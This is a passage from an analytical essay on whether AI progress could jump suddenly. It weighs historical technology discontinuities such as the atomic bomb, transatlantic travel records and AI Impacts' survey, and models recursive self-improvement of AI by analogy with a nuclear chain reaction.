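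The wartime scientists used cruder tools. They calculated by hand and with IBM punched-card machines, which the laboratory was running by April 1944 (Archer, 2021, *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*).

The example also mixes up two bombs. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium and depended on implosion. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium without implosion, so a project with plenty of suitable uranium could have built it even with no way to simulate an implosion. Martin's statement that a chain reaction needs many breakthroughs at once is truer of explosions than of chain reactions in general, since Fermi's team started a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

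These mistakes matter for one part of the argument. Martin imagined a single list of parts, all of them necessary. In Ord's diagram of the project, some steps are unavoidable but others have alternatives. A country needed either a uranium or a plutonium bomb, and it could produce the material for either in more than one way. The lack of centrifuges was therefore no obstacle, even though they were potentially the best method.

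But alternative routes don't create useful intermediate stages. Suppose a route to the bomb has five necessary parts and a project has an 80% chance of completing each one in time. Its chance of finishing is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A second, independent route with the same odds raises that to 55%, but a project that completes only four parts of each route still has no bomb.

The other wartime programmes are better evidence for Martin's claim than his own example. Japan had about 100 researchers working on a bomb, and the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists in 1943. German physicists mismeasured a material they could have used in a reactor, ruled it out and never discovered the error. If bombs had been like guns, these smaller programmes would have produced worse bombs, but none of them produced a bomb during the war.

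So Martin's argument holds with one correction. A nuclear weapon requires at least one complete route, not every part on a fixed list, but an incomplete route still has no military value.

### Why the first bomb was already useful

Korzekwa writes that the first version of a major technology is nearly always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message the length of a couple of tweets, and it failed completely after three weeks. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

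Korzekwa calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows of and attributes this to the constraints on the Manhattan Project, which had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material. Its engineers therefore solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

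The anonymous critic disagreed strongly. Obtaining the material was the hardest part, and physics determined how much a bomb needed, so a weaker test device would have saved nothing. The critic noted that engineers later had to work hard to make nuclear weapons as weak as large conventional bombs.

Korzekwa replied that he had meant a device with much the same explosive power but too big and heavy for an aircraft to carry. The critic answered that the Hiroshima bomb was already the heavy, inefficient prototype, and that it still far surpassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa called this a fair point, but said that the bomb contained something like a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which was a strong reason not to proceed by trial and error.

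Ord's accounts broadly support the figure, since 60% of $1.83 billion is $1.1 billion, although much of that paid for plants that could also supply later bombs. Both sides think that scarce material made early experiments unattractive, but they differ over whether the physics of fission would have made the first bomb formidable anyway. On energy per kilogram, the critic seems to be right. Even a bomb with the same yield as the one dropped on Hiroshima but ten times the weight would have released about 340 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

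Korzekwa argues that the laser's physical advantage over other lamps was at least as large as the advantage of nuclear weapons over conventional ones. Yet the first laser was of little use, because its inventor could build a poor one cheaply and improve it later. If Korzekwa is right, users get a large physical advantage suddenly when each attempt is very expensive, and more gradually when attempts are cheap. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

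### Theory before the device

A government will pay for an enormous project with no useful intermediate stages only if it has good reason to think the project will work. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* emphasises that the American government approved the bomb project mainly on the basis of physicists' pen-and-paper calculations. Nobody had yet demonstrated a chain reaction, and physicists had predicted roughly how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any.

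In July 1941, four years before Hiroshima, British scientists estimated that a uranium bomb would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. By Ord's figures, the Hiroshima bomb was about four times as powerful, partly because it contained more uranium than they had assumed. Their cost estimates were much less accurate. They expected a plant to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that, and their estimate of the running cost per bomb was about 70 times too low.

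Governments could therefore predict from theory roughly what a bomb would do, but not what it would take to build one. Even so, Korzekwa notes that the project's own scientists gave widely varying predictions of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail entirely.

Steam engines developed in the opposite order. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the theory of how efficient a heat engine can be until 1824. Meanwhile, engineers improved their machines by trial and error. As a reader of Korzekwa's post pointed out, Thomas Newcomen's engine was practical only for pumping water out of coal mines, and engines weren't good enough to move vehicles until about 1800. The coal mines were essential because they gave a very bad engine a use while engineers learned to make better ones.

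Theory let the builders of the first nuclear weapons aim beyond the threshold, but those weapons were still far from the limit of what was possible. *Kilotons per kilogram* calls the Hiroshima weapon "still a very crude nuclear bomb", and the best weapons of 1960 released about a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the first ones. The bomb therefore doesn't support the idea that a technology's first version will be nearly perfect if its designers can use theory to calculate the best design before they build it.

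AI resembles steam more than fission in this respect. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* observes that researchers can predict near-term scores on particular tests fairly well, but not what AI will be able to do in the longer term or how that will affect the world. The essay warns against substituting polls of scientists for the kind of calculation physicists could make about fission.

Trial and error generally favours gradual progress, since developers need something that works before they can improve it. An AI developer without a theory is unlikely to aim at a distant threshold, but might still cross one by accident.

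### Which causes could recur in AI

Grace wrote that the move from chemical to nuclear energy "has no obvious analog in AI". This is the most important difference, because the gap in energy between the two explains the size of the jump. Anyone claiming that AI has a counterpart would have to identify a source of intelligence far more powerful than current methods, with no methods of intermediate power.

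*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* suggests that humans might be evidence of a source of intelligence that nobody yet understands. In this dialogue, set in the late nineteenth century, a gradualist and a catastrophist discuss whether explosives will ever make a sudden leap. The Sun plays the part that humans play in the AI debate. It might be an enormous ordinary fire, or it might run on something unknown. Similarly, a human might be a larger system of the same kind as a neural network, or might work on a different principle.

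One reader complained that the author chose an example where the catastrophist happens to be right. A similar dialogue could have had a nineteenth-century catastrophist predict personal jetpacks or routine travel to Mars. Another reader noted that the Sun produces very little power for its size, so its existence did not suggest that anyone could release nuclear energy in a sudden burst.

The analogy also has a weakness on the AI side. Nineteenth-century physicists could calculate how long the Sun would last if it ran on combustion or gravitational contraction, and both lifetimes were too short to fit the age of the Earth that geologists inferred from rocks. That was an argument for an unknown source of energy. Nobody has a comparable calculation showing that larger or better-trained neural networks can't do what brains do.

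Late understanding is easier to imagine in AI, and Byrnes's undiscovered brain-like algorithm would be an example. But the algorithm would produce a large jump only if it were far better than existing methods, so this possibility depends on the missing gap between old and new methods. Yudkowsky proposed that the counterpart of a critical threshold is the point at which AI can sustain its own improvement. This needs separate treatment because it concerns how fast one system improves rather than how much better a new technology is than an old one.

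A surge of spending is the easiest cause of a jump to reproduce, since it requires only a decision. It would be less likely to produce a jump in AI, because developers can train small, cheap models before large ones, and each attempt needn't use up years of a country's supply of some rare material. Secrecy and haste could make a jump more likely. Korzekwa thinks that under the right conditions, such as a state project costing many billions of dollars, even the first version of an important AI capability could be advanced enough to pose a major global risk.

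## Surveys of many technologies: how often jumps happen

People use guns, aircraft and atomic bombs as examples because each illustrates a point, so we can't learn from them how often technologies jump. To find out, AI Impacts collected many more cases between 2015 and 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

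### How the survey measured jumps

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies in which progress might have jumped, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They asked for ideas on Facebook and Quora, searched for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered rewards, which Discover Magazine reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then looked for data on quantities that each technology should have improved. They did not finish examining about fifty of the suggestions.

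For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and worked out how many years early the point had arrived. Suppose the best machine scored 600 five years ago and scores had been rising by two points a year. A new machine that scores 800 beats the old record by 200 points, which is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

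A discontinuity counted as large if it was at least 100 years ahead of the previous trend, and as robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. The test for robustness was subjective, and only 14 of the 39 large discontinuities passed it. The growth in book production after Gutenberg failed because the data were so sparse and noisy that being a century ahead of the trend was not very surprising.

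### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities.

| Event | Quantity that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
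| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | about 130 |
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
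| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which a material can lose all electrical resistance | 140 |

Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* that she would be surprised if correcting the errors in the data added or removed more than three entries.

Several of these events are a poor guide to what technology could do at the time. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and Grace suspects that shooting a shell 25 miles high had been feasible for some time but not worth doing.

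The size of a jump can depend heavily on exactly what is measured, as the telegraph shows. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a 140-character message, it was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, but for anything longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 10% chance per century. This average weights all trends equally, whether they cover fifty years or five thousand. Pooling all the years instead lowers the rate to about 0.02%, mostly because some trends include thousands of years with very poor data.

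Large, robust discontinuities also supplied 14% of all progress in the average trend. This is consistent with a 0.1% chance per year, because a rare jump can cover a large share of the progress. Suppose a quantity rises from 0 to 100 over a thousand years, and a single jump provides 14 of those points. The chance of a jump in any given year is 0.1%, but the chance that a particular level is first reached in a jump is 14%. The takeoff debate is about one particular level, roughly human ability, so 14% is the more relevant figure.

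Both numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Even so, 18 of the 38 trends had no discontinuity of ten years or more, although people had suggested many of the cases because they suspected one. The researchers could also have missed some jumps, which would make the numbers too low, because they studied several trends only briefly and some of the data were poor. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

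Even so, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This is slightly inconsistent with AI Impacts' separate page on AGI, where the group calls the base rate "extremely low" based on about five verified cases.

Changes in the rate of progress may matter as much as the jumps themselves. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made this count quickly and said somebody should check it. If the count holds up, a jump is often a sign of faster progress to come.

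### Two smooth trends in AI

The survey included two measures of AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. In image recognition, the 2012 network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two years of competition results, so it is weak evidence either way. The data for chess programs are much better, covering 1984 to 2018. The five-year jump mentioned earlier stands out only because the rest of the record is so smooth.

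Measuring jumps in years of progress makes it hard for a fast-moving field to show a discontinuity. A ten-year jump makes a technology about 10% better if it normally improves by 1% a year, but about a thousand times better if it normally doubles every year. A reader of one of the later surveys considered a case in which the United States revealed a secret $1 trillion AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing power for the largest AI systems was then growing so fast that, by the reader's calculation, this ten-thousandfold leap would have equaled slightly less than four years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it even as a moderate discontinuity.

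So the smoothness of AI trends on this measure doesn't rule out leaps that would be shocking to live through.

### Thresholds on another dimension

The transatlantic flight of 1919 fits neither of Martin's explanations. Effort wasn't low, since a newspaper had offered a large prize, several teams were competing, and aircraft had just been used in a world war. Aircraft were also useful long before they could cross an ocean, so they weren't a technology that fails to work at all until every part works.

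Aircraft gained speed for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 26 knots, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, and even this estimate is generous because it compares the aircraft's top speed with the liner's average. By the time an aircraft could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping, it averaged 106 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the resulting jump at 351 years.

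A rough formula shows where that number comes from. If the new technology starts level with the old one,

size of jump = years spent below the threshold × (yearly gain of the new technology / yearly gain of the old one)

Aircraft gained about 80 knots in 16 years, or 5 knots a year. Liners had gained about 0.22 knots a year since 1841, so at that rate they would have needed about 360 years (16 × 5 / 0.22) to gain as much. Subtracting the ten years since the last liner record leaves a jump of about 350 years. If aircraft had been able to cross the ocean after two years, the jump would have been about 45 years. Steady progress in speed and range combined to produce a sudden change in crossing time.

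For intercontinental missiles, the threshold itself required a jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so how far it goes depends on how fast it is launched. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, and assume the best launch angle of 45 degrees,

range = speed² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires a launch speed of about 5,000 metres per second, which means a forward speed of around 6,900 knots. The last aircraft in this record, from 1945, crossed at 288 knots.

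According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the first missile would have avoided a discontinuity of more than a century only if its forward speed had been below 2,314 knots. At that speed, it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7 probably averaged about 10,000 knots.

Grace notes that an observer could have predicted this jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, so anyone following both trends could have seen that weapons would cross the ocean much faster once rockets had the range. Christiano makes a similar argument about new technologies generally. He thinks they usually start out worse than what they replace, and that in important fields people start investing heavily before the new technology overtakes the old one. An observer can then follow two continuous curves and estimate when they will cross.

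The AI version of this idea concerns uneven skills. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to be good enough at everything before regulators allow it on the road. By then it may be far better than a human at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly. Similarly, the first AI that can do a whole job may be far better than people at most parts of it.

AI Impacts doubts that this would produce a large jump. It argues that new technologies replace old ones all the time but large discontinuities are rare, and that people can usually combine a new tool with human work before the tool can do everything. This reply depends on whether the work can be divided. Travellers could in principle have crossed the Atlantic partly by air and partly by sea, but nobody used this to beat the liners. The benefits of AI will arrive gradually if AI and people can divide a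 job between them, but otherwise AI's strengths will have little effect until its weakest necessary skill is good enough.

### Whether effort makes progress smoother

The survey's clearest pattern is that discontinuities were more common in product features than in other measures, such as overall performance or value. AI Impacts used "features" to mean attributes that are desirable but not the main point of a technology, such as the size of a ship. Trends in features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a large discontinuity.

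This is what Christiano would predict, since engineers put most of their effort into a product's main purpose. But another explanation is that features such as length and height are easy to measure, so researchers are more likely to find jumps in them. People may also be better at suggesting jumps in features than jumps in other quantities.

The survey didn't test the low-effort theory directly. Grace lists as an open question whether trends have fewer discontinuities when more people are trying to improve them. The closest thing to a test is the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner, and the record rose in small steps. Later, in the age of aircraft, fewer people seem to have cared about the record, and it rose in larger steps. AI Impacts says this "weakly supports" the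 idea that neglected measures jump more. The evidence is weak because the technology changed along with the level of attention.

Grace also leaves open whether technologies with more components improve more smoothly. The ten-component example earlier suggests that they should, at least if each component helps on its own. But the eight trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy, even though fewer things contribute to basic physical quantities than to complicated machines. The energy of particle accelerators, for instance, had no discontinuity of ten years' progress.

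We can learn from the survey that jumps happen, and roughly how often they happen in a sample biased towards them, but not whether the enormous effort going into AI should lower that figure.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. The editors who compiled the list presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He classed 12 of the 32 actual or possible discontinuities as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

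His sample includes many technologies that few people would think to nominate, such as roller coasters, hearing aids and condoms. But he relied on his own judgement instead of measurements. Even if every judgement is correct, a sample of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37%.

Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 cases would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules, which would be 8% of all the technologies. A member of AI Impacts compared the two studies and found that the group had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered plausible big jumps, and had found large, robust discontinuities in three of them. Applying that proportion to the 24% gives about 10%. Seven cases are very few, but both estimates are well below 32%, as one would expect if AI Impacts' sample favours jumps.

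Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump. Excluding printing, the average wait was 88 years from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later. That implies a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. The yearly figure is probably too high, because the average leaves out technologies that have yet to jump, and these may have the longest waits.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, partly because he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been one. He said he wasn't making this adjustment in a principled way. Readers pointed out that GPT-3 had continued an existing relationship between a model's size and its performance.

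Shah thought 24% was a reasonable probability for a big jump at some point in a field's history. He gave AI a much lower probability, partly because the takeoff debate is about a jump near human-level ability, and a jump could come at any other point. He also argued that AI had already had sixty years of work and a great deal of effort, that nobody could point to anything likely to cause a jump, and that the jump Yudkowsky describes is far larger than most in Sempere's list. He conceded that nuclear weapons and spaceflight may seem predictable only in hindsight.

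Shah then went through the 12 big cases. Petroleum use rose sharply in the 1850s, but he thought this happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and doesn't show that heating or transport suddenly improved. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War because governments spent heavily on it, which is what Christiano's view predicts. The MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and its advantages took decades to develop.

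He accepted printing, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and, more tentatively, rockets and aluminium. That is about five of the 50, or 10%, which matches the estimate based on AI Impacts' data. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because all these people judged many of the same famous cases.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts survey, describes in a post for AI Impacts four patterns that tend to occur around major advances. One is that first versions are nearly always terrible, though the atomic bomb was an exception. He attributes their flaws to the compromises engineers make to reach a milestone. For example, the first aircraft to fly non-stop across the Atlantic was a bomber modified for range above everything else. It took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland.

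Progress then tends to speed up. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Korzekwa suggests that progress speeds up because the first version of a technology leaves many easy improvements to make. He gives computer chips as a counterexample, since their performance kept rising at much the same rate through several changes of technology.

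He also found that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Penicillin, for example, followed another drug so effective that people called it the "magic bullet". In several cases, counting this earlier progress removes most of the apparent jump. He admits the pattern may be trivial, because technology in general was accelerating, and on an accelerating curve every advance follows a period of unusually fast progress.

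The fourth pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. The team behind the first transatlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and their disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Disagreement among AI researchers is therefore poor evidence that a major advance is far away, although experts presumably also disagree about many things that never work.

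If AI follows these patterns, the first system with an important new ability will be unimpressive but will improve quickly. People could then study a weak version, but perhaps only for a short time.

A reader objected that Korzekwa had drawn his cases mainly from suspected discontinuities. The reader said that guns, computers and mobile phones had developed without a comparable breakthrough, and that AI might too. The reader also suggested that AI might resemble large ships, with most of the progress coming from larger versions of existing systems. Korzekwa thought the first objection was basically right. In response to the second, he noted that the height of buildings had tracked the underlying technology very poorly, but he doubted that AI would follow this pattern, because dangerous AI abilities are much more valuable than tall buildings.

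### Choosing the baseline

The size of a jump also depends on what one expected beforehand. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead if ship sizes should have grown exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had followed something closer to a hyperbola:

size = constant / (year of the asymptote − current year)

On this curve, warship size heads towards infinity in the late 1860s. A ship of any size in 1858 could therefore be only about a decade early, so the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

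The hyperbola fits the past better, but its forecast was very poor, since on many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years. Anyone who chooses it because it removes the jump is choosing the baseline to get the conclusion they want.

Several other entries in the table also depend heavily on the shape of the assumed trend. If we assume that liners' speed grew by a constant percentage, the 1919 flight was about 100 years ahead of the trend instead of 351. Aircraft on the Atlantic route doubled their speed between 1937 and 1945, so an exponential trend based on those two points cuts the R-7's jump from about 500 years to under 30. Two points are too few for a reliable trend of any shape. The atomic bomb's jump, however, stays enormous on every trend that AI Impacts tried.

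Statistical research on individual technologies suggests another baseline. Farmer and Lafond (2016) found that long-run performance behaves like a random walk around an exponential, so progress varies from year to year around a steady average rate. If a technology improves by 10% in an average year, with a normally distributed variation and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it would practically never make eleven years of progress in a single year.

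That can be consistent with AI Impacts' results, because the two kinds of study track different things. A trend for steamships follows one technology, while a trend for crossing the Atlantic covers both ships and aircraft. Many of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' survey came when a new technology took over an old task. Smooth progress in neural networks would therefore be weak evidence against a jump from some other kind of AI, such as the one Byrnes expects.

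### Choosing the reference class

A more general objection is that one can get almost any forecast by choosing the right reference class. In AI Impacts' data, for example, 69% of the trends in product features had a large discontinuity if one counts the less robust cases, compared with 38% in technical features and none in product performance. Neither of the two AI trends had one. A forecast could therefore depend on whether one compares AI to ship size, which jumped, or to chess programs, which didn't.

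The same difficulty affects the low-effort theory. One participant in the debate over Yudkowsky and Christiano's views pointed out that the Wright brothers' field was neglected if defined as powered aeroplanes, but fairly crowded if defined as flight, which included balloons and airships. After any jump, one can usually define the field narrowly enough that it was neglected. Others replied that narrow fields should be jumpier, because the ups and downs of many subfields average out in a broad field. This argument, like Shulman's about large numbers of contributors, fails if one subfield can outweigh all the rest.

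A forecaster can reduce this freedom by choosing the class before looking at the results and giving a reason why its members should behave like AI. Product performance is probably the best match in the survey, since AI companies are trying to make their systems generally useful. That class favours gradual progress, but the evidence comes from six trends.

Another of Sempere's readers shared the anonymous critic's suspicion that researchers can make almost any jump disappear in hindsight. This reader thought the question of continuity was nearly useless, and that it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had been "continuous" for the Aztecs or for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns.

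Sempere answered that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. He knew that radar had improved through several versions, but he still counted it as a jump, partly because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. That is a fair defence of his own list, but it helps AI Impacts less, because AI Impacts compares each advance with the best earlier one anywhere in the world. Spanish ships could have improved by a few per cent a year for centuries, without a discontinuity, and the Aztecs would still have faced all of that improvement at once.

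## The nuclear chain reaction as a model of self-improving AI

Some writers on AI takeoff compare self-improving AI to a pile of uranium that starts a chain reaction once it is large enough. In 2015, Grace warned readers not to confuse this with the other nuclear comparison, about the atomic bomb's sudden advantage over TNT.

As people add uranium to a pile, little happens until the pile reaches critical mass. The reaction then grows much faster than anyone could add material. Similarly, an AI might gain little from working on itself until it reaches some level of ability, after which each improvement leads to more.

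Either comparison could hold without the other. A new kind of AI could be far better than its predecessors but bad at improving itself, and one that is only slightly better could start improving itself very quickly.

### From Turing's question to Fermi's pile

The comparison between minds and atomic piles goes back at least to Turing (1950), who was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to. On this view, someone can put an idea into a machine, but its response soon fades, as a piano string does after the hammer strikes it. A neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size likewise causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably keep growing until it destroyed the pile.

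Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and turned one idea into a whole theory, while animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He had no proof either way, and described such passages as "recitations tending to produce belief".

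Turing asked about ideas that lead to other ideas, while Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits his paper with originating the singularity concept.

Good's conclusion that an intelligence explosion would follow was too strong. He gave a reason to expect each machine to produce a better successor, but an explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly from one successor to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there may be no explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if the process has to wait for some other input.

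Yudkowsky returned to the pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a 2008 post from his debate with Hanson. The post describes how Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court in Chicago. The multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, was the key number. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, the team began pulling out the neutron-absorbing control rods. After each step the counters clicked faster and then levelled off, at one point exactly where Fermi had said they would. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the last rod out by another twelve inches and announced that this time the reading would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes, and he let the pile run for 28 minutes.

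Yudkowsky argued that a tiny change in k, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, separates a reaction that settles down from one that keeps growing. Anyone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been dangerously wrong.

One reader thought the story worked against Yudkowsky, because Fermi had trusted a precise model, whereas Yudkowsky was urging Hanson to be less confident in his. Another reader replied that Hanson's model was only a rough fit to a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model that could quantify the threshold.

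### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

After n generations, a chain reaction is k^n times its original size. Over 100 generations, a reaction with k = 0.98 shrinks to 13% of its original size, while one with k = 1.02 grows about sevenfold. After 1,000 generations, the first has practically vanished and the second is about 400 million times its original size.

How quickly a reaction grows depends on how long a generation lasts. At k = 1.0006, Fermi's pile needed about 1,155 generations to double. It doubled in two minutes, so its average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. In a bomb, k is much higher and a generation lasts around ten billionths of a second, so the whole reaction is over in about a millionth of a second.

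A pile below the threshold still responds to neutrons from outside. If a steady source supplies S neutrons per generation, the total settles at

S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S / (1 − k)

The output is therefore 10 times the source at k = 0.9, 100 times at k = 0.99 and 1,000 times at k = 0.999. An experimenter can use the measured output to predict the threshold. If adding one layer raises the output from 10 to 20 times the source, k has gone from 0.90 to 0.95, and another layer with the same increase in k would bring it to 1.

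The approach to the threshold therefore gives plenty of warning, as long as the pile has time to settle. The output takes about 28 generations to get within 5% of its final level at k = 0.9, 300 at k = 0.99 and 3,000 at k = 0.999. If each generation lasts a tenth of a second, even the longest wait is only about five minutes.

AI would give much less warning of this kind. If developers need six months to build each new system, 300 generations would take 150 years. The feedback strength could rise from 0.9 to above 1 within a few years, long before progress reached the levels the formula predicts for 0.9 or 0.99.

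### When AI does the research

Technologies before AI also contributed to their own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. The important question is how strong the feedback is. Yudkowsky later recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement a mind gets from using its existing abilities to improve itself.

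Researchers now often express these returns as r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency here means how much AI work developers get from a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the total research done so far. With suitable units, the definition of r gives

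A = R^r

More efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

dR/dt = A = R^r

The growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of R:

growth rate of A = r × (dR/dt) / R = r × R^(r − 1)

R always increases. If r is above 1, the exponent r − 1 is positive and the growth rate rises. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

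Each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the number of AI researchers by 2^r, but the next doubling requires twice as much work. The number of researchers grows faster than the work only if r is above 1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year, so efficiency doubles roughly every eight months.

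| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 4th | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7th | 2 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| 10th | 1 month | 8 months | 64 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 6.7 years | 23 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, they take less than three years, and the equation then predicts infinitely many more within another four months. Something would obviously stop the doublings before then, and Ord, who analysed such equations for Forethought, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes the prediction of infinitely many.

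Ord thinks the equations leave out the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, as in nuclear physics. They assume that every small improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, developers may need months to train a new model. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can be extremely fast but can't become infinite by any particular date.

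He suggests a more plausible sequence. AI shortens the generation time, so growth speeds up. Once the generation time can't fall further, growth continues at a high but steady percentage rate, then levels off as the remaining improvements run out. This could still be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

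The threshold at r = 1 also differs from the one at k = 1. In a pile, a disturbance dies out below k = 1, and just above it the number of neutrons doubles at regular intervals. Software keeps improving below r = 1, but more and more slowly, and above r = 1 each doubling takes less time than the last.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so researchers estimate r from the history of software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* concludes from such estimates that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it.

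Even if r is above 1, how quickly progress accelerates depends heavily on its exact value. At r = 1.2, the doubling time halves after six doublings of efficiency, but at r = 1.9 it halves after about two. The estimates of r come from a period when people did the research and had more computing power every year. If the extra computing power caused some of the progress in that period, estimates that attribute all of it to researchers will be too high.

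In March 2025, Davidson estimated that, overall, AI would most likely compress three years of progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one. 80,000 Hours calculates that with efficiency tripling each year, three years of progress means a 27-fold gain. A company that could run 10 million digital workers at the start of the year could run about 270 million by the end.

Davidson's earlier forecast of about three years from 20% to full automation came from a model he built for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. On his best guesses, feedback from AI's help with research and the wider economy shortens the transition from about 12 years to about five. The three-year figure is the median when he also varied the uncertain inputs. The model assumes that ability rises continuously with research effort, so its smooth results aren't evidence against a jump.

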